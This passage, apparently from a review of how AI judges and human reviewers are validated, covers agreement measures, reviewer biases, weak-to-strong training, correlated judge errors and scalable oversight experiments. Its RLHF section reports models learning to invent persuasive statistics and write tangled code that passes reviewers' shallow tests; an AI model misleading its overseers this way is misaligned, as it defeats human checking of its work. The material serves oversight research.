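| Judge A | 3 | 5 | 2 | Toxic, 8 to 2 |
| Judge B | 0 | 0 | 10 | Not toxic, 10 to 0 |

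Judge A interprets the comment exactly as the people do, but when either label would do, the people pick "not toxic" and Judge A picks "toxic". Under forced choice, only Judge B agrees with the human label, so Judge B looks better.

Now suppose the platform wants to hide any comment if more than half of people accept "toxic" as a reasonable label for it. Eight of the ten people accept that label for this comment, so the platform should hide it. Judge A would hide it, but Judge B would leave it up.

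Merging the forced-choice labels more carefully does not solve the problem. A majority vote reduces the human ratings to "not toxic". Recording that 70% chose "not toxic" and 30% chose "toxic" preserves more, but it does not show whether seven people were sure the comment was harmless or only two were. Guerdan and colleagues therefore compare the share of people who accept each label with the judge's share, and add up the squared differences. In this example, 80% of people accept "toxic" and 70% accept "not toxic". Judge A's shares are identical, so its distance from the human ratings is 0. Judge B's shares are 0% and 100%, so its distance is 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73.

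The researchers tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and relevance, under both kinds of instruction. For each of many agreement measures, including kappa, they took the highest-scoring judge and checked how well it did two practical jobs: deciding which outputs to filter out, and estimating what share of outputs have some property. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement did up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing response sets.

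Forced choice could change the rankings greatly. In an example from the paper's August 2025 preprint, Mistral Small was the best judge but ranked second worst under forced choice. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which ranked first under forced choice, performed 30% worse than Mistral Small. In a newer example that accompanies the researchers' code, OpenAI's o3-mini is the best judge but ranks fourth under forced choice.

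"Best" here depends on an assumption about the human response sets, which Guerdan and colleagues had to model because the existing datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people. They used β for the chance that someone who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the table above, β is 5/7 for the people, because five of the seven who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers could measure β for the models, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 when they rated the fluency of summaries. For people, they tried a range of values based on those of the models. How much damage this does in a real project depends on where its raters fall in that range, which the experiments could not establish.

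Some reversals appeared even when the researchers set β to zero for people, so that only the models' ratings were ambiguous between labels. On fluency, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude Sonnet 3.5. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo on that basis would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

The remedies take fairly little work. A developer can add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or write instructions that state how to resolve doubtful cases. A developer who already has forced-choice labels can collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings on about 100 items, which was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. These remedies don't make the raters correct on matters of fact. If everyone who rated Kempe's proof had marked "valid" as the only reasonable verdict, their response sets would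 have been unanimous but wrong.

### How closely judges follow people on different questions

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared the same judges with the same people on three different questions. Three people and five language models rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life, in eight Indian languages. They rated task quality (whether the answer met requirements that a reader could check), linguistic acceptability, and hallucinations, meaning invented content. The correlations were:

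| | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 0.474 | 0.357 | 0.364 |
| Between a judge and a person | 0.418 | 0.207 | 0.239 |
| Between two judges | 0.530 | 0.356 | 0.349 |
| Judge–person as a share of person–person | 88% | 58% | 66% |

Every figure compares two individual raters. Comparing the judges with the three people's average rating would have raised their correlation on task quality from 0.418 to 0.519, above the human level.

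Mukherjee and colleagues call task quality objective and the other two questions subjective, and conclude that judges agree with people much less on subjective questions. The questions can be grouped differently, by whether human judgement settles the answer or is only evidence of it. Whether an answer reads naturally in Tamil depends on how it sounds to Tamil speakers, so the raters have authority on linguistic acceptability, and the judges' low agreement with them counts against the judges. Three raters are a small sample of a language's speakers, but they agreed modestly with one another, and the judges agreed with them much less than that.

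Whether an answer contains invented facts is mostly a matter of fact. A human rater who doesn't know the rules of an Indian savings scheme may accept a made-up interest rate that the judge correctly marks as false, or the judge may make the mistake instead. The 66% agreement on hallucinations could reflect either kind of error. To find out, someone would have to check the claims on which they disagreed.

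On the two questions labelled subjective, the judges agreed with each other about as much as the people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with the people. A developer who saw only the agreement among the judges could easily have mistaken it for reliability. Averaging the judges' scores helped on task quality, where two judges together came closer to the other raters than a single person did. On the other two questions, the researchers extrapolated from groups of one to five judges and estimated that no number of judges would match one person, although a very large group would come close on hallucinations.

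The contrast with task quality is based on a single checkable question, and its size varied greatly by language. The correlation between judges exceeded that between judges and people by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu.

### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who want to replace human annotators with a model need to know how much agreement is enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) argue that the usual scores have no accepted threshold. They also point out that these scores can show that a model matches the annotators, but not that it is the better choice.

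Their test compares the judge with each person in turn:

1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items. The judge labels it too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher counts how many of the remaining people chose the same label as the judge, and how many chose the same label as the person set aside.
3. Whoever matches more of the remaining people wins the item, and a tie counts as a success for both. This gives two percentages for the whole sample: how often the judge did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge.
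4. The researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's percentage, because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts. If the judge's percentage exceeds the reduced figure by more than chance would explain, the judge has beaten that person.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several statistical tests at once. A judge that beats at least half of the people passes.

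The allowance lets a judge pass while doing slightly worse than the people. Suppose the judge does at least as well as an expert on 85 of 100 items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 90. Subtracting the 20-point allowance lowers the expert's score to 70%, so the judge wins by 15 points.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With suitable prompting, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench. Failing on MT-Bench does not prove the models were worse than people, because the test is hard to pass when the sample is small or the annotators often disagree, and MT-Bench annotators agreed on only 66% of items. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

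The test can pass a poor judge, as one result shows. People had rated machine-written summaries for consistency and given the top mark 89% of the time. Mistral's small open model also gave the top mark very often. It therefore passed easily on consistency and came out ahead of the other models on the dataset overall, although its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues recommend giving rare labels more weight when one label dominates.

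Unlike a plain agreement score, the test shows whether adding the judge would be as useful as hiring another annotator, but shared errors are still a problem. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when labels are categories, a judge that always returns the majority vote gets a perfect score. This is because an annotator who votes with the majority can only tie with the judge, and one who votes against it matches fewer of the other annotators. When labels are on a numerical scale, the ideal judge returns the average.

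Suppose three reviewers all approve a program with a security hole, and the judge flags it. The researcher sets aside each reviewer in turn and checks whether that reviewer or the judge agrees more with the other two. The judge loses all three comparisons because the reviewers all agree with each other and none agrees with the judge. In this test, a "better alternative" is a better representative of the group. That is the right standard when the group's view settles the question. When the group can be wrong, Calderon and colleagues themselves use gold labels, which are established by a more rigorous process, such as an exam's answer key. They also drop the allowance when the aim is to show that a model outperforms people.

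### Whose judgement counts

Majority vote is an especially awkward standard for hate speech. Calderon and colleagues note that the person who spots the offensive content is often a single annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, and they suggest changing the test to give minority votes more weight. If she recognises a coded insult that the others have never heard, they would probably change their labels once she explained it. But if everyone understands the words and they still disagree about whether the comment is acceptable, no further fact about the comment will settle it, and somebody has to decide whose view counts.

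In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues argued that scoring a classifier against majority labels hides how many people disagree with it. Because annotators sometimes contradict themselves, the researchers estimated each annotator's stable opinion and compared the classifier with those opinions instead. The score for detecting toxic comments fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since no single verdict can match people who disagree.

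Gordon and colleagues followed this with *Jury Learning* (2022). Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The operator then specifies the make-up of a jury, for instance with more members from the groups that a kind of abuse usually targets, and the system combines the predicted labels of annotators who fit. In the study, juries chosen by practitioners changed 14% of the classifications. Every moderation tool trained on majority labels already has an implicit jury, made up of whoever did the labelling. Jury learning makes the operator's choice of jury explicit, but it cannot show that the choice is fair.

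It also raises the question of whether a predicted verdict is good enough. Suppose a model could forecast a real jury's decision 99% of the time. One could argue that people should still keep the final say on contested values:

1. When people disagree about values, a decision's claim on those who lose depends partly on who made it and whether they can challenge it.
2. A forecast of what people would decide is not a decision by those people.
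3. So an accurate forecast does not give a tool the authority to decide.

When human judgement settles a question, predicting that judgement accurately doesn't give a model the right to decide, just as a polling company that had called every election correctly for fifty years would have no right to appoint the government. People also change their minds after hearing arguments, so a model trained on last year's verdicts will keep predicting last year's views until someone retrains it on new verdicts.

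The second premise is hard to dispute, but the first supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. A community can't vote on every comment, and people routinely delegate decisions without giving up authority. It could adopt a tool while keeping the power to overrule it and hear appeals. The argument therefore rules out a tool that nobody can overrule, but it allows one that makes most everyday decisions.

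People with authority over a rule can also misapply it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a game's official scorer. The players have to accept the scorer's ruling as final, but the scorer is still trying to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. Hart distinguished this from a different game, in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is.

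A platform's policy team is in the scorer's position whenever it rules on a particular comment. It can rewrite the policy, and its ruling may stand, but if it misread the comment, it misapplied its own rule. A tool can point this out without challenging the team's authority. Counting that disagreement as the tool's error assumes that the team reads every comment correctly because it makes the rules. The team should instead review the comment, consider the tool's reasons, and then correct the ruling, confirm it, or change the policy if the case exposes something the team had not considered.

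## Reviewers' errors and how tools inherit them

Reviewers of AI output make both random and systematic errors. A policy team that misreads one comment may have been in a hurry, but a team that misreads most comments written in a particular dialect is making a systematic error. Random errors show up as disagreement between reviewers, but reviewers can agree closely when they all make the same systematic error.

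In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to decide whether 400 short texts were factually consistent with a source, with three workers per text. The labels were mostly noise, as the workers agreed with one another only 60.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.07, which is barely better than chance. Two experts labelled 222 harder examples, on which language models had disputed the existing label. They agreed on 75.7% before discussing their differences and on 93.2% afterwards, so better reviewers and some discussion can evidently remove a lot of noise.

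### Confident wording

Reviewers who pay attention can still make systematic errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. As an attention check, the researchers included some responses that belonged to a different prompt. The workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so few workers can have been clicking at random.

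The workers' ratings were still skewed. A refusal to answer lowered the overall rating much more than a factual error did. The workers also marked the misplaced responses as less factual, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression influenced the workers' other judgements.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors, especially in assertive text. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not neutral, since they were testing their own hypothesis. But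 if those labels are roughly right, a majority vote among more crowdworkers would not help, because crowdworkers tend to make the same mistake.

Some AI judges have a related weakness. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a small judge, Llama 3 8B, accepted 91.4% of correct answers in plain wording but only 53.6% when the same answers sounded unsure. The larger 70B version's rate fell only from 90.1% to 86.5%. The small judge caught more wrong answers in confident wording (59.4%) than in plain wording (46.2%), whereas confident wording misled Hosking's crowdworkers. People also distrust hedging, but the results don't show whether the small judge learned its bias from them.

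### Answers trained for approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reviewers rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If reviewers trust confident answers more than they should, this training rewards the chatbot for sounding confident, whether or not it is right.

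*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects reviewers. Thirty-five people recruited online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, read a question about a long passage, along with a model's answer and its argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The researchers tried two reward models for the question task, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences.

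| | Questions, specialised reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in reviewers' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Reviewers' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Reviewers' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

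Reviewers approved more of the outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise in approvals.

RLHF had made the outputs harder to check. Reviewers were putting in no less effort than before, spending slightly longer on each program (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. When answering questions, the model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics that one reviewer cited as a reason to agree. When programming, it wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests reviewers tended to try. When Wen and colleagues used the correct answers as the reward instead, the model's accuracy improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward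 caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

These models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and reviewers with more time might have caught more errors. But many oversight jobs also give reviewers only a few minutes. A tool that hasn't changed can agree with them less often just because the material has become more deceptive. A perfect checker, for example, agrees with reviewers exactly when they are right, so on the programs it would have agreed with them 68.7% of the time before RLHF and only 54.3% afterwards.

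### When the model was right and the reference label was wrong

Nahum and colleagues wanted to know how often a model's apparent mistake is really a mistake in the label. They took 160 examples from each of four public datasets, in which earlier annotators had marked whether a text was consistent with its source. A group of four language models, including GPT-4, relabelled the examples. Wherever the group's label differed from the original, two experts who had seen neither label judged the example independently, then tried to resolve any disagreement.

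| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Experts found the label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Across the four datasets, the experts sided with the models in about 46% of the disagreements. When the models were more than 95% confident, the experts sided with them more than two-thirds of the time. One original label, for example, marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a source describing Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. GPT-4 alone was 73% accurate against the original labels and 83% accurate against the corrected ones.

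The corrected labels probably overstate the models' accuracy a little. The experts reviewed only the items on which the models and the original annotators disagreed, so mistakes that both made went uncorrected and still counted as right answers. The two experts were among the paper's authors.

Leading experts make such mistakes too. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. At first, the researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several of them wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In each of these cases, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

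Two other problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers changed the answer key to accept each convention the models had chosen. Without these checks, the benchmark would have penalised models for correct answers, the best model most of all.

Each answer to the physics problems was a number, or a sequence of numbers, that was hard to guess, so two people who made independent mistakes would rarely give the same answer. If Astra matched a specialist's answer, both were probably right. Matching verdicts are much weaker evidence that a judgment is correct when the only choices are "safe" and "unsafe", because any two mistakes on the same item will match.

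### Four routes into the tool

A developer can pass reviewers' errors on to a tool by choosing the judge that agrees most with the reviewers, rewriting its prompt until it agrees with them, training it on their labels, or setting its cut-off to match their verdicts.

Researchers routinely choose judge models by their agreement with human reviewers. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in language teaching, compared three judge models on 48 tasks that people had already marked. The best combination of model and prompt agreed with the human marks at a kappa of 0.75. *L2-Bench* also had the judges mark reference answers written by experts, which is a useful test because it doesn't depend on how reviewers marked the AI's answers. It can show that a judge is too harsh on good answers, but not that it is too lenient on bad ones.

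The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how selection by agreement can go wrong. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they built a simple grader to imitate their reviewers, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. The grader approved any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. Its verdicts correlated with the reviewers' at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two reviewers. The full set of tests, about 34 per program, defined the correct verdict in the experiment, but its correlation with the reviewers was only 0.49. A company choosing between these two graders by agreement with reviewers would have picked the two-test grader, even though it was less accurate.

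Tools also inherit reviewers' errors through prompt rewriting, but more gradually. *llm judges arent the shortcut you think* (2025), a blog post about search engines, describes how teams start with human labels, write a prompt that approximates them, and then apply the prompt to searches and documents that nobody has labelled. Any mistake the prompt has picked up then carries over to all the new material. People can read a prompt, so mistakes in it are much easier to spot than mistakes stored in a model's weights. For example, if a developer has added "accept claims that cite an official source" because it raised agreement, a colleague may notice that this is a bad rule.

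Models trained on human evaluations "inevitably inherit" the biases and inconsistencies in them, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. Results from Nahum and colleagues fit this. They scored how well nine models separated consistent texts from inconsistent ones, using both the original and the corrected labels. The seven language models used without further training all scored higher on the corrected labels, while the two smaller models trained on examples from the same datasets, with the original labels, both scored lower. One of these, DeBERTa-v3, fell from second place to eighth, but the other fell only from first to second, so training on flawed labels does not always do serious harm. Removing or reversing the most suspect training labels improved the trained models by up to 4%.

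"Inevitably" is probably too strong, because a model can train on reviewers' labels without learning much of their judgement, good or bad. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained three open models on human ratings of health answers in Indian languages. Training widened the spread of the models' marks from about a third of the human spread to all of it. But their correlation with the human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, so they still ranked the answers very differently.

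A threshold chosen to agree with reviewers can reproduce their errors even when the monitor scores every bad record above every harmless one. In the earlier example of 10,000 records, 100 were bad and the reviewers flagged 60 of those. Suppose a monitor gives the 100 bad records the highest suspicion scores. A threshold just below the hundredth score would flag all of them and nothing else. But if the reviewers missed the 40 subtlest cases, and those are also the lowest-scoring bad records, the threshold that agrees best with the reviewers flags only the top 60, so the monitor misses the same 40 records.

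If the reviewers had missed 40 of the 100 bad records at random, choosing the cut-off that maximized agreement with them would have given the right one. Flagging all 100 would produce 40 disagreements, while flagging only the top 60 would produce about 48. A bad cut-off is also the easiest of these errors to fix, since a developer with better labels only has to change one number.

### Weak-to-strong training

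Much depends on whether a capable model that learns from flawed labels ends up as flawed as its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human reviewers:

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
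3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best that the student could have done. They called this the ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student had recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

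Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, the task closest to a judge's work. The study is therefore less encouraging for judges than its headline results.

To see how much the students were imitating, Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer on test items. This agreement rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The two can agree on correct answers only where the supervisor is right, so the excess must come from shared errors. If the supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, they make the same mistake on at least 10%.

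The researchers also measured agreement separately on items the supervisor got right and items it got wrong. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to reproduce because they don't fit what it has already learned.

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's errors, even before it had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels was highest recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when agreement with the supervisor's labels was highest. That difference directly measures how much performance can be lost by choosing a version of a model for its agreement with a flawed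 reference.

Burns and colleagues then changed the training so that the student could disagree with its supervisor. Ordinary training penalises the student for every mismatch with the supervisor's label. They added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own verdict:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the supervisor's label + α × mismatch with the student's own verdict

Here α sets how much weight the student's own verdict gets. Suppose the supervisor labels a program "safe", but the student gives "unsafe" a 90% chance. Ordinary training pushes that 90% down towards zero. With α at 0.75, the loss is lowest when the student gives "unsafe" a 75% chance, so it can keep its verdict. The same term also helps the student keep a wrong verdict.

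With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the extra term raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. Its agreement with its supervisor had fallen as its accuracy rose, so anyone who scored it against the supervisor would have thought it was getting worse. But the term slightly hurt smaller students, and on some datasets it made little difference or did harm.

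Later work also links these gains to disagreement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a strong student can beat its weak supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. It also warns against training the student for too long. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with small open models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when their mistakes before training differed from the supervisor's. The link weakened but remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

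Goel and colleagues also looked at items that the supervisor got wrong but that the student could get right after training on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, students got 71.9% of these items right, but still repeated the supervisor's mistakes on the other 28.1%.

Human reviewers' mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably represent human behavior well, because they learn from so much human writing. Such a model could learn to predict what a reviewer would say instead of working out what is true. Experiments that use small models as supervisors could therefore understate how readily a model would copy human reviewers' errors.

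### Reviewers who see the tool's verdict first

Errors can also pass from the tool to the reviewers. Many companies save time by showing reviewers the tool's verdict and asking them to confirm or correct it. A busy reviewer may accept a plausible verdict without much checking. If the company then uses the reviewers' answers to validate or retrain the tool, it is partly using the tool's own verdicts.

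In the earlier example, reviewers who are 80% accurate and work independently agree with a 60% accurate tool on 56% of items. If they instead see the tool's verdict first and adopt it in half the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to 78%, although the tool hasn't changed. The reviewers' own accuracy falls to 70%, because they give up correct verdicts more often than wrong ones.

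With a 90% accurate tool, the same habit would raise agreement from 74% to 87% and the reviewers' accuracy from 80% to 85%. Deferring to a good tool therefore makes the reviewers more accurate, but it also makes them a worse check on that tool. The share of items that both get wrong would rise from 2% to 6%, and none of these errors would show up as disagreements.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that a model's arguments for its answer can sway reviewers, who accepted many more wrong answers when the arguments were more persuasive. But every reviewer saw the model's answer, so the study cannot show how they would have judged without it. A direct test of this loop would use items with known answers and randomly assign reviewers to see the tool's verdict either before or after giving their own.

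*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a post on the University of New Hampshire's computer science site, warns against letting people "rubber-stamp" a model's output. It suggests having people take the first step and AI then extend their work. A company that can't do this for every item could have reviewers label a random sample without seeing the tool's verdicts. If reviewers agree with the tool much less often on that sample than on the rest, they have probably been deferring to it.

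### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

Besides inheriting its reviewers' errors, a judge may make its own because it doesn't know enough to grade an answer, and a high average can hide this. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how well judges could tell whether answers were correct. They wrote 160 new questions about business and finance, with reference answers by human experts, and added questions from MT-Bench after correcting its wrong reference answers. People labelled 1,200 model responses to these questions, and each judge also answered the questions itself.

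The judges graded well on questions they could answer and much worse on the others, even when their overall agreement with the human labels was high. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions, and agrees with experts on 95% of the responses to those questions but on only 60% of the rest. Its overall agreement is 88%, but that figure would mislead a company that used the judge mainly on hard questions, where agreement would be close to 60%.

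Giving the judge an expert's answer largely solved the problem, since the judge then only had to compare two texts. Another model's reference answer is less safe, because it may be wrong in the same way as the response. MT-Bench contained wrong reference answers until Krumdick and colleagues corrected them. An expert still has to solve every question once, but the judge can then grade any number of responses to it.

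*Do Before You Judge* (2025) sorts questions into four groups by whether the judge and the model it grades each answer correctly. Validations could report agreement separately for each group. The group in which both are wrong matters most for oversight, because a judge that reaches the same wrong answer has no basis for marking it wrong. In one variant of the test, the judge has to solve the question before grading. This should help on questions where the judge tends to accept a plausible response, but it can't help much where the judge's own solution is wrong.

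Human reviewers can also be unsure whether a response is correct, and some validations let them say so. The labels published with *No Free Labels* include "Not sure" as an option, which records doubt that a forced choice would hide. For one GPT-4o response in a conversation about pension plans, one annotator chose "Correct" and two chose "Not sure".

### Checking one model with another

If human labels are unreliable, a developer might use a second AI model to check the first. This works well if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the second rejects any answer that differs from its own. If their mistakes are independent, the second model catches 90% of the first model's errors. If the second makes the same mistake on 70% of the questions the first gets wrong, it catches only 30%.

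Goel and colleagues measure this overlap, or similarity, with a version of kappa. Its expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. Two such models, each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions, would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The two models that share seven out of ten mistakes agree on 94% of questions, so their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Without the correction, any two very accurate models would look similar just because both are usually right. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer, so two models that divide their probability almost evenly between the same options count as similar even if they choose different ones.

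The researchers used this measure to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges graded answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, which gave a separate measure of their accuracy. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation was legitimate, because better models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65, and were generally higher for smaller judges.

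In one case, a large Qwen model graded a much smaller Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right on 41% of questions and the Llama model on 51%. Developers often avoid using a model to judge its own answers, but another model from the same family may be hardly more independent. The pattern also held between models from different companies.

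Goel and colleagues then grouped 130 models by their accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks and compared mistakes only between models from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent tests by Hossain and colleagues, described above, also found that leading models from different companies make many of the same errors. Goel and colleagues found only correlations, and multiple-choice questions may not represent the long records that monitors read.

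If the trend continues, a second model will become a weaker check at the same time as people find it harder to spot mistakes themselves. Developers could look for a judge whose mistakes differ from those of the model it checks, but that judge may be less accurate. To measure how similar their mistakes are, someone has to know the right answers, which is why the studies above relied on exam questions.

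## Scalable oversight experiments, where the answer is known but hidden

In another kind of test, researchers choose exam questions whose answers they know, hide the answers from a judge, and give the judge some help from an AI. They then score the judge's final answers against the correct ones. A judge who rejects a wrong answer gains a point, even if most reviewers would have accepted that answer.

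Research on *scalable oversight*, meaning ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided, often uses this design. The "judge" in these experiments is whoever gives the final verdict, either a person or a language model. The aim is to help the supervisor, whereas the weak-to-strong experiments train a stronger model on the supervisor's labels.

The results below need to be compared with the accuracy of both the judge alone and the AI alone, because a rise in the judge's accuracy doesn't by itself show that the help worked. Suppose a person answers 50% of questions correctly alone and 70% after talking to an AI that is right 80% of the time. The person would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers.

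### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed an early version of this design in 2021. She called it *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

1. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They can question it or retrain it, but they can't use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written.
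3. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check how well they did.

One of Cotra's examples was medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any doctor has read, but also from much outdated and mistaken advice. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only the good advice from it. With more capable future models, everyone may be in the position of these non-experts, with no experts to check the result.

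*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment of this kind, in a simplified form. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many subjects. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

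| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. They found it useful to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, and to restart the conversation and ask again to see if the model contradicted itself.

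The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers also excluded one person from each group who had scored too high alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), since the design requires people who know less than the model. Even with the feedback, participants were sometimes confidently wrong. When the four people's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, their MMLU answers were right only 81% of the time.

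### Deferring to the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data from this experiment and found a less impressive explanation for the MMLU result. Participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Longer conversations may just be a sign of harder questions, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

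A rough calculation shows how well this strategy could work. MMLU questions have four options. If people know a share k of the answers and guess the rest, their accuracy alone is

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572

which gives k = 0.43. Suppose they now accept the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, and it is right on 57.2% of those. Their accuracy becomes 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed. The calculation assumes that people know which answers they know, and that the model does no worse on the questions they can't answer. It doesn't prove that participants used this strategy, but they could have reached their score without spotting a single mistake by the model. The strategy also stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

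Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on subjects that few participants knew: medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions with two options each. They knew that the model, GPT-3.5, was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

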